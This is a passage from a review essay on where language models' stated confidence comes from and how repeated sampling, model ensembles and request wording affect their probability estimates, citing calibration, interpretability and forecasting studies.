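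The errors had no common direction across items, and Potash infers that the models do not share a rule of thumb. But the Bayesian sampler also predicts errors in both directions, as it did for the weather. Let p be the probability that the source is careful, and let a and b be the chances of closure if it is careful or careless. With d as the pull towards one half, the direct estimate exceeds the total on average by

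d × (1 − 2d) × (2p − 1) × (a − b)

This is positive when the more likely kind of source makes closure more likely, and negative when it makes closure less likely. It is 3.7 percentage points when d = 1/7, p = 0.8, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. Potash has published the data, so researchers could check whether the errors follow this rule.

The classic fallacies are a poor test because they appear in models' training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option, answered the original version of a Linda-style problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. Chance errors from small samples would not be so uniform. Jev more likely recognized the famous problem and was misled by the unfamiliar one.

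A better experiment would use new questions about everyday events, with no probabilities in the prompt and a separate conversation for each answer. A model would answer each question about a hundred times with reasoning switched on, and again with it off. The researchers would plot the variance of its answers to each question against m(1 − m), where m is the mean answer. In the Bayesian sampler, the slope and intercept of that line determine the number of samples and the strength of the pull towards one half, β. These two values predict how far the identities will be from zero. For example, a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of −0.024 imply five samples and β = 1. The sum P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) should then average 0.143, with no parameters left to fit.

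There is no reason to expect a model that calculates to meet that prediction. The same is true of a model that sometimes falls back on 50%, because its answers would vary least on questions near 50%. The same people should also answer each question several times, so that one model's variation is compared with one person's.

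## Where does a model's stated confidence come from?

When a language model answers a trivia question and adds "I'm 90% sure", it is estimating the chance that its own answer is right, rather than the chance of an outside event such as a candidate winning an election. That number could have at least three sources. It might reflect how often the model would give the same answer if asked again, the token probabilities behind the answer, or a separate assessment the model makes after answering.

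Consistent mistakes help distinguish these explanations. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia 100 times, and it answers "Sydney" 95 times, although the capital is Canberra. If stated confidence reflects how consistently the model gives an answer, its stated confidence in "Sydney" should be about 95%.

If the model reads off token probabilities, its confidence should also be high. On a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, the two explanations predict the same number, because at a temperature of 1 a letter with a probability of 95% comes up in 95% of draws. They differ for longer answers. A model might divide its probability among "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "Sydney, New South Wales", so that each wording is fairly improbable even though the answer is the same. Its confidence would then be low if it read off token probabilities, but high if it reported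 answer consistency.

If the model nearly always uses the same wording, only a separate assessment could make it doubt "Sydney". The model may have learned that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra, and this could count against the answer after the model writes it, even though it didn't prevent the mistake. But a separate assessment could also repeat the mistake. So when the wording hardly varies, low confidence in a reliable mistake fits only a separate assessment, while high confidence fits all three explanations. The best test would compare right and wrong answers that a model gives equally often.

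### A rating formed before the request

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for where Gemma 3 27B computes its stated confidence. Gemma represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in 62 successive layers. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones.

The researchers used this restriction to test when Gemma forms its confidence. Their prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". At the line break, Gemma has processed the question and the answer but not the request. If the activations there determine the rating, Gemma must have formed its confidence before processing the request. The researchers changed those activations and observed the effect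 on the rating.

| Intervention | What the researchers did at the line break | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added or subtracted the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases | Rose or fell accordingly |
| Patching | Scrambled the answer, which sent ratings to the bottom of the scale, then restored the original activations at the line break alone | Partly recovered |
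| Noising | Replaced the activations with an average over many questions | Some changed |
| Swapping | Inserted the activations from a different question | Moved towards the other question's rating |

Making the same changes one token later had no effect. Swapping activations between questions is the most informative of the four changes. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered a high rating, while those from another high-confidence question had much less effect. If the line break held only a summary of the answer, activations from any other question should have been equally disruptive.

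A fifth intervention stopped one part of the prompt from drawing on another. When the last token before the rating could not draw on the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. When it could not draw on the line break, about 21% changed. This effect appeared only with a very short prompt. With the full ten-step scale, blocking the line break made no difference, probably because the information could still reach the last token through the hundred or so tokens in between. The line break is probably the main route for confidence but not the only one.

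Kumaran and colleagues found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, noising the line break had little effect because the reasoning trace held the same information in many places. The claim that Gemma forms its confidence unprompted is open to some doubt, because the prompt began by introducing a question and an answer the model had given before, which might suggest that a check was coming.

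The results suggest that Gemma's stated confidence is not simply a readout of token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the last token before the answer, where Gemma generates the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence. But the additional information in the activations did not make stated confidence any better than average token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, stated confidence was higher for the right one 71% of the time, compared with 75% for average token probability.

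The study shows less about sampling. Gemma rated its answer without generating any others, so it was not counting sampled answers the way a person in the sampling theories counts remembered days. It could still have an internal measure of how concentrated its answers would be. Kumaran and colleagues did not repeat each question to see how consistent the answers were, so they could not test whether the line break holds such a measure or a separate assessment of the answer.

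### Doubting an answer after giving it

A follow-up by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether Gemma can recognize its own mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and then judged whether each answer was right. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. By these figures, about five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 18% of those it accepted.

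The researchers compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person who cannot recall a name may still recognize that her guess is wrong. They argue that a model with only token probabilities could not do this, because the answer it chose is always the one with the highest probability. That is slightly too strong, since a model whose best answer has a probability of only 30% could flag that answer as probably wrong, though it would have no better one to offer. Gemma sometimes did give a better answer on a second try, which raised its accuracy to 79.2%. The temperature was zero, so random sampling could not explain the improvement.

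Gemma's stated confidence predicted which of its wrong answers it would reject, but token probability did not. In 74% of pairs made up of one wrong answer that Gemma accepted and one that it rejected, it had earlier stated higher confidence in the accepted one. This shows that two of Gemma's self-assessments agree and that neither is a readout of token probability. But Gemma may have rejected mainly the answers it would rarely have repeated, in which case answer consistency could also explain the result.

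Meyer, Rossi and colleagues came closer to separating the two in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). They asked two models 100 trivia questions, recorded each model's stated confidence, and then generated three more answers to each question. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about 95% of the time, while agreement among the answers did so 77% to 79% of the time. In six of the 17 mistakes, all three extra answers repeated the error. Stated confidence therefore seems to contain information that agreement does not. However, there were few mistakes, and three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement.

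The advantage may not hold on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on 50 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's answer consistency correlated slightly more strongly with correctness than its stated confidence did (rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.21). With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance.

### What models learn when they have to predict their own accuracy

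In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Each model predicted before answering, so it had no answer to check. The study measured a model's true accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option.

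Before training, the percentages the models wrote were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics the researchers had left out of the training set. Some of this improvement may come from the change of method, because the researchers read a number directly from the trained models' activations instead of having them write a percentage. The researchers also gave the untrained models plain text without the usual chat format, which may have made their percentages worse.

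The training target was accuracy, but on most new topics the models had learned to predict something else. For a question with M options, Yax and colleagues define consistency as

1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's answers, −Σ p log p. The result is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Take a question with four options where the model picks one wrong option 95% of the time and divides the other 5% evenly among the remaining three. H is then 0.253 and log 4 is 1.386, so consistency is 0.82. The formula does not depend on which option is correct, so a question that the model gets right 95% of the time has the same score.

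| | Usually right | Usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's favorite option | 95% | 95% |
| Consistency | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Chance of a right answer | 95% | 1.7% |

A model that tracks consistency will be equally confident about both questions. The trained models behaved this way on medical topics they had not seen in training, such as ophthalmology. For Qwen3.5-9B, predicted accuracy correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with true accuracy. Predicted accuracy was far too high for many questions that the model reliably got wrong, and it never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing.

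The exception was arithmetic, where the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the new arithmetic questions closely resembled those in training. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine or academic subjects, the predictions followed consistency again. Across all the data, the further a question was from the training questions, the more closely predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training and learned how accurate they were on particular kinds of questions later.

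Yax and colleagues suggest that consistency carries over to new topics because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal difference between them. If so, some confident mistakes can't be detected from inside the model. This seems to conflict with the finding that Gemma can reject some of its wrong answers, but Gemma was examining finished answers, and Yax and colleagues' models were much smaller. Their result also describes what the models learned in training, so it doesn't explain where an untrained model's stated percentage comes from.

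A model's stated confidence may have little to do with that particular model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and programming. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. A Claude model's self-assessments matched a Gemini model's performance about as well as they matched its own. When Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which every model agreed, the link between confidence and performance collapsed.

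Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but reasoning models were trying to solve the problem when asked how confident they were. The other confidence estimates may be formed separately from answering, but they seem to reflect how hard the question looks rather than what the particular model knows.

### From internal signal to stated number

A model's activations can contain accurate information about how likely it is to be right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had three small models answer each question 50 times to measure how often they were right. They looked for a direction (a weighted combination of the activations) that predicted this accuracy. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the best direction had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, even when the prompt did not mention confidence. A second direction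 predicted the model's stated confidence.

The two directions were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Using another method, Miao and Ungar found that the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply. They conclude that solving a problem interferes with the model's rating of its confidence.

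The sharp reversal calls for some caution, because the two extreme values come from different layers. Predictions from unrelated directions can also partly agree, if they rely on features of the activations that tend to rise and fall together. Still, if stated confidence were mainly a readout of the accuracy signal, the two directions should have been much more alike.

Other parts of the network seem to push the stated number up whether or not the answer is right. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, took wrong answers that two small models had rated with high confidence, replaced each with the right answer, and had the model rate it again. In some cases, the model was much less confident in the right answer than in its own wrong one. The researchers used these cases to trace which connections in the network accounted for the difference in confidence.

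Zhao and colleagues found that cutting about 3,000 connections, less than 1% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. Within each model, different sets of questions mostly involved the same components. Because they picked cases where the truth lowered confidence, these components may matter less in other cases. But the finding suggests that none of the three explanations is complete, because a stated number can also reflect a tendency to write high numbers.

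Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four confidence signals in 23 versions of open models. Each version answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The signals were:

- the token probability of the chosen letter
- the share of ten answers that agreed
- a phrase such as "possibly" or "I firmly believe", converted to a probability using native speakers' ratings
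- a stated percentage

Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by answer consistency, phrases and, last, stated percentages. The percentages were often multiples of five. Some were below 25%, which makes little sense for a model's best guess among four options, since at least one option must have a probability of 25% or more. If the percentages simply reported token probability or consistency, they should have been about as well calibrated. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the percentages, though, because it included models that weren't trained to follow instructions. That training improved the calibration of phrases and percentages but worsened that of token probability and consistency.

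The ranking also depends on the kind of question. When the researchers removed the answer options and compared two of the signals in five models, phrases were better calibrated than token probabilities, though both were poorly calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 49 percentage points for phrases and 54 for token probabilities. In a free answer, token probability partly measures how predictable the wording is, as in the example with several ways of writing "Sydney".

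Calibration was best in English, although the difference from French was not significant, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain the gaps between languages. Readers also interpreted the phrases differently across languages, so a phrase that is well calibrated for one audience may mislead another. Italian and Hindi speakers perceived more confidence in the most hesitant phrases than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers perceived less in the most certain ones.

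### Does confidence change what a model does?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, let models decline to answer questions to test whether confidence affects anything besides the number a model writes. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions and got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. It was more likely to abstain on questions where its earlier confidence, based on token probabilities, had been low. Confidence predicted abstaining much better than question difficulty did.

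The researchers then steered Gemma's activations towards low or high confidence. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered furthest towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered furthest towards high confidence, compared with 28.2% without steering. This effect is large, but it is partly a result of how the researchers chose the steering direction. They compared cases where Gemma strongly favored an answer over abstaining with cases where the two were closer. Steering along that direction might therefore directly change how likely Gemma is to abstain, without changing the probability it assigns to its answer being right.

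The results for stated confidence avoid this problem. In all four models tested, stated confidence and token probabilities each predicted whether the model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the other. The correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was the worse predictor of whether an answer was right.

In this experiment, Gemma's activations just before its answer already contained much of the information behind both signals. In the line-break study, activations at the same point contained little information about stated confidence, and changing them had no effect on it. The format may explain the difference. A model can weigh options listed in the prompt before it chooses, but when it answers freely, it has nothing to assess until it has written something.

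Models don't consistently reason longer when their confidence is low. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models often wrote shorter reasoning traces when they were confident, but several open models wrote longer ones. Confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that stated confidence changed during conversations mainly in Qwen 2.5 7B, where it depended on how long the conversation had lasted. A different measure, the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true, changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer.

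### By-product or second look?

Psychologists and neuroscientists have a similar debate about people. In first-order theories, the same evidence that makes someone choose "Sydney" also determines how sure she feels. In second-order theories, she evaluates her choice using partly separate information, so she can realize right after answering that she was wrong. This evaluation may still be biased, since people tend to become more confident in an option simply because they chose it.

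The autocorrelated Bayesian sampler is a first-order theory, because it computes confidence from the same mental samples used to make the choice. It predicts that someone who mostly remembers hearing about Sydney will choose it and feel confident. The model could explain second thoughts only if she kept sampling after answering, or drew on memories that played no part in the choice.

Yax and colleagues point to a 2021 experiment in which Caziot and Mamassian found that people's confidence in what they saw reflected self-consistency more closely than accuracy. The trained models behaved similarly on new topics, but the measures differ. Caziot and Mamassian used the chance that a person would give the same answer again. For a model that answers "Sydney" 95% of the time, that chance is about 0.95, not 0.82.

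First-order theories fit the models that predicted their accuracy before answering, while second-order theories better fit Gemma's ratings of finished answers. When people's confidence resembles the consistency of their answers, this suggests that both come from the same few mental samples. A similar pattern in a language model is weaker evidence of sampling, because the network can compute how concentrated its distribution of possible answers is without sampling any of them.

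## Does asking a model the same question many times help?

People can improve an estimate by guessing twice and averaging the guesses. In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, list the mean squared errors:

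| Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately (255 people) | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Three weeks later (173 people) | 542 | 610 | 447 |

Averaging reduced the error of the first guess by 8% when the second came immediately, and by 18% when it came three weeks later.

Arithmetic guarantees part of this gain. The squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the two guesses minus the square of half the difference between them, so the average does at least as well as picking one of the two guesses at random. But it may not beat the first guess, especially when the second is worse. If a person's first guess made the best use of everything she knew, adding a second could not improve it. The gain suggests that each guess uses only part of what she knows, as it would if she based each on a few mental samples.

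If so, a delay should help by letting her draw new samples. The table implies that people's two guesses typically differed by about 19 percentage points when they made the second immediately, and by about 23 when they made it three weeks later.

Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 611 students, and the average again beat both guesses. The evidence that waiting increases the benefit was mixed. After the delay, the average's gain over the second guess was larger, but its gain over the first was about the same. In the original data, only the gain over the first guess was significantly larger after the delay.

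The benefit was small in a much larger data set. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analyzed 1.2 million guesses from a Dutch casino chain's competitions, in which visitors estimated the number of objects in a giant champagne glass. The correlation between guesses by the same person was above 0.8 when they were entered at the same time and about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. People chose when to guess, so something other than the delay may explain part of this drop. After allowing for learning between guesses, the researchers calculated that an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be worth about 1.5 guesses from different people.

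### Averages and agreement

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly has two main uses. For a numerical question, the user can average the answers. If a model gives a 60%, 75% and 66% chance of rain in three separate conversations, the average is 67%. For a question with a definite answer, the user can take the most common answer and treat the share of answers that match it as a confidence score.

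Measuring agreement is harder when a model can word the same answer in several ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. Semantic entropy is then

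−Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over all groups c

where p(c) is the probability of an answer in group c. The main version uses the model's token probabilities, but a simpler one uses the share of answers in each group and works about as well. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times:

| Ten answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 "Canberra", 3 "It's Canberra", 3 "The city of Canberra" | 1.09 | 0 |
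| 4 "Canberra", 3 "Sydney", 3 "Melbourne" | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 "Sydney", 3 "It's Sydney", 3 "The city of Sydney" | 1.09 | 0 |

The wording varies equally in all three rows, but the model seems unsure of the city only in the second. In the third row it is consistently wrong, and semantic entropy cannot distinguish this from the first row.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from 2023, with ten answers to each question. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was lower for the right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy that ignores meaning. The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. For example, when a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different answers and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

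### Why the benefit runs out

Suppose n estimates each have an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their sum is n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With r = 0, the variance is σ²/n, so ten estimates cut it to a tenth. With r = 1, it is σ² however many estimates there are. In general, n estimates reduce the variance as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones would. For r > 0, this number never exceeds 1/r.

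| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 estimates | Worth of 10 estimates | Worth of unlimited estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Answers from separate conversations are independent draws, so it may seem odd that their errors are correlated. The draws are independent only for a fixed question. If a model tends to answer too high on one question and too low on another, all its answers to the first question will share one error and all its answers to the second will share another. Let τ be the standard deviation of these shared errors across questions, and σ_w the standard deviation of repeated answers to one question. Then

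r = τ² / (τ² + σ_w²)

If a model's shared errors are typically 15 percentage points and its repeated answers vary by 5, then r = 0.9. Asking it a thousand times is worth about as much as asking 1.1 independent models of the same quality once each. In the casino data, the variance of people's personal biases was about twice that of their random noise, which gives r = 2/3 and the limit of 1.5 people.

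Using models from different companies does not remove the correlation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth 1.18 independent ones. Spiro incorrectly gives about 1.3, which is the limit for an unlimited number of such models. The formula printed in the paper can't be right, because it would make perfectly correlated forecasters more useful than independent ones.

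The correlation of 0.77 also overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap. Spiro defines the error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If two forecasters correctly give a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, both have an error of 70 points, although neither made a mistake. If we use the Brier score of Metaculus's own forecasters (0.084) as a rough measure of this unavoidable error, the correlation between the models' remaining errors is closer to 0.5. The 0.77 figure is still the right one for calculating how much averaging would improve the models' scores.

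Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the estimates share. The mean squared error of an average is the square of its bias plus the variance given above, and only the variance shrinks as n grows. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, and the average of their estimates was still 11 points too high.

### One model many times or several models?

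Repeated sampling helps most when single answers are sometimes absurd. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked ten older models 15 questions about how many marbles, sweets or coins would fit in various containers, 15 about what certain economic and other figures would be in 2024, and 51 about what share of the vote Kamala Harris would get in each US state and Washington, D.C. They drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and compared four ways of getting an estimate. The table gives the average error on the container questions as a multiple of the true number.

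| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at temperature 0 | 6.55 | 1.04 |
| Mean of 30 answers | 3.12 | 1.29 |
| Most common of 30 answers | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Median of 30 answers | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The median was the best method, or tied for best, for all ten models. It greatly improved Llama's estimates, probably because a few wildly wrong answers barely affect it, although Chuang and colleagues could not confirm this explanation. It barely improved GPT-4's estimates, which were still no better than answering "zero" every time. The median forecasts of Harris's vote also leaned towards the Democrats, as we would expect if the model's answers shared that bias. Probabilities can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so taking the median corrects less when a user asks for a percentage.

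Newer models show smaller gains. For *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) put eight estimation tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 times each. They also formed a mixed group with ten answers from each model. Averaging their percentage errors over the eight tasks gives these results:

| Source of the 30 answers | Typical error of one answer | Error of the average answer |
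|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 32% |
| Ten from each model | 33% | 22% |

Claude gained least because its answers hardly varied. When it estimated a company's share price from earlier prices, averaging 30 answers made no difference. This happens when every answer is on the same side of the truth, so no errors cancel.

The mixed group's advantage is less secure than it looks in the table. One task, estimating the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, produced enormous errors. Without that task, Gemini's averaged answers were off by 12% and the mixed group's by 15%. The mixed group was the most accurate on only three of the eight tasks. But mixing did protect against choosing the wrong model, since Gemini was the best single model on some tasks and by far the worst on the subway.

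Forecasters who pay for each answer also have to decide whether to ask the same model again or ask a different one. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five answers among five models, using 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. They also gave the models relevant information collected in advance. The best team had two answers from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok ranked only third on its own, but replacing it hurt the team's performance the most, because its forecasts differed more from the others'.

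Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the best team never takes all its answers from one model. This had to be true of five-answer teams, because they collected only three answers per model. Their other comparisons are better evidence. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the mixtures also averaged more answers, and the researchers chose the best team using the same questions on which they scored it.

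Variety among forecasts doesn't help if they contain too little information. For *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected one forecast from each of 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions. On the 94 questions resolved after all the models' training data ended, the average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The models had no access to search, and their average was no better than chance at ranking true statements above false ones.

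A statistical model that learned from older questions how to weight the 15 forecasts scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', and its weights were almost unrelated to the models' accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from those models lowered the combined estimate. Douven takes this as evidence that the benefit comes from combining different errors. But forecasting 50% on every question would achieve almost 90% of this improvement over the plain average, so much of the gain may have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

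Models can also discuss a question before answering. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room, where they exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on an answer. One task was to estimate the number of disks in a photographed jar. The estimates that mixed groups agreed on were more accurate than the average of their members' initial answers, but this was not true for groups of three copies of one model, whichever model was used. The results were similar when the models judged scientific papers.

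Copies of one model may fail to gain accuracy as a group because they have the same knowledge and make the same mistakes, so they can correct little in each other. Even so, Google's model alone was more accurate than the mixed groups on the jars and in forecasting the 2026 World Cup, and Anthropic's was more accurate on the papers. A user who knows which model is best for a task should probably use it alone, but the best model changed from task to task.

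### What agreement can reveal

Disagreement among a model's answers is a useful warning. If a model names three different cities as the capital of Australia, at least two must be wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because the model may be repeating either a correct answer or the same mistake.

The second cause is apparent in questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy, calculated from five answers, distinguished right from wrong answers to such questions only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers trained on the models' activations reached 77% to 92%. The models therefore contained information about correctness that was not apparent from their repeated answers, although the classifiers needed examples of right and wrong answers to find it.

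*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at answers that two small models gave a probability of at least 95%. Agreement among ten new answers separated right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time for one model and 52% for the other. More than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through all ten attempts.

Majority voting can make a stable mistake worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A single answer is right 40% of the time, but the majority of three answers is right only 35% of the time, and the majority of eleven only 25%. In practice, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models worse on most hard science problems.

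Larger models and longer reasoning do not solve the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. It also cites a result that GPT-4.1, on a set of very difficult science questions, was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its answers agreed.

For future events, the share of a model's answers that agree is a poor substitute for a probability, even when the model's estimate is accurate. If a model correctly estimates a 70% chance of rain but always gives the more likely outcome, it will answer "rain" in all of 100 conversations. A user who reads this as a 100% chance of rain will get a worse Brier score on average than one who asks the model for a percentage and gets 70%.

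## How does the wording of the request change the probability a model gives?

A user who wants to know the chance of rain can ask a model for one percentage, either immediately or after reasoning. She can also ask for a probability for each kind of weather, several estimates of the same chance, or a word such as "likely". If models judged by drawing a few samples, as people seem to, we would expect the following.

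| Request | Expected answer if the model relied on a few samples |
|---|---|
| One number | Too close to 50%, and different from run to run |
| A probability for each possible answer, adding up to 100% | Lower confidence in the favorite than if the model had judged it alone |
| Several weighted estimates | A steadier average, provided each estimate uses new samples |
| A number after reasoning | Less pull towards 50% and less variation, because longer thought allows more samples |
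| A word | The same estimate, made vaguer by the translation |

### One number on a scale

With five samples and β = 1, the Bayesian sampler can produce only 14, 29, 43, 57, 71 or 86%. Language models also use few values, but not the same ones. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible ratings, and its three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its answers. The most common rating was 90, 95 or 100, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

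The bunching seems to come largely from the models' tendency to write certain numbers. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading out. The models still favored round numbers on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73. Switching from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale helped a little. On a measure of how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, where 1 means the ratings used all the information available, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89.

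Asking for answers on smaller scales made them less accurate in Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. The experiments cover about 31,700 evaluation units, each consisting of one question put to one model under one set of instructions. The models include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and several smaller ones. In one experiment, four of the smaller models answered word problems with exact answers under Bayes' rule. When the problems stated percentages, scales of 0–13 and 0–15 both raised the average error by 6.8 percentage points compared with 0–100.

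Rounding can't explain all of this, because rounding to a whole number on a 0–13 scale moves an answer by at most 3.8 percentage points. The models probably also had trouble converting percentages to an unfamiliar scale. Dai and Wang's task required no such conversion, and a model scores higher on their measure when it rates right answers above wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers.

### A probability for every answer

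Suppose a question has four possible answers and someone judges the probability of each one separately, with five samples and β = 1 each time. The Bayesian sampler's average estimates then add up to 9/7, or 129%. An answer with a true probability of 80% gets 71% on average. If she then divides the estimates by their total to make them add up to 100%, that 71% falls to 56%.

Lower confidence would help an overconfident model. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared three requests. The first asked for one answer and a confidence level, the second for two guesses with a probability for each, and the third for all possible answers with probabilities that add up to one. For open-ended questions, the third request also included "None of the above" to cover answers the model hasn't listed. The table shows Brier scores on multiple-choice questions. For comparison, the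 last column gives the score a model would get by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time.

| Model | One answer | Two guesses | All answers | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.426 | 0.392 | 0.247 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.199 | 0.232 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.178 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.197 | 0.163 | 0.204 |

With the usual request for one answer, every model scored worse than it would have by always giving the same confidence. Asking about all the answers helped every model, although Qwen3-4B only matched the score for constant confidence. The models' accuracy hardly changed. Asking about all the answers also made GPT-4.1 better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right one higher confidence 76% of the time, up from 65%.

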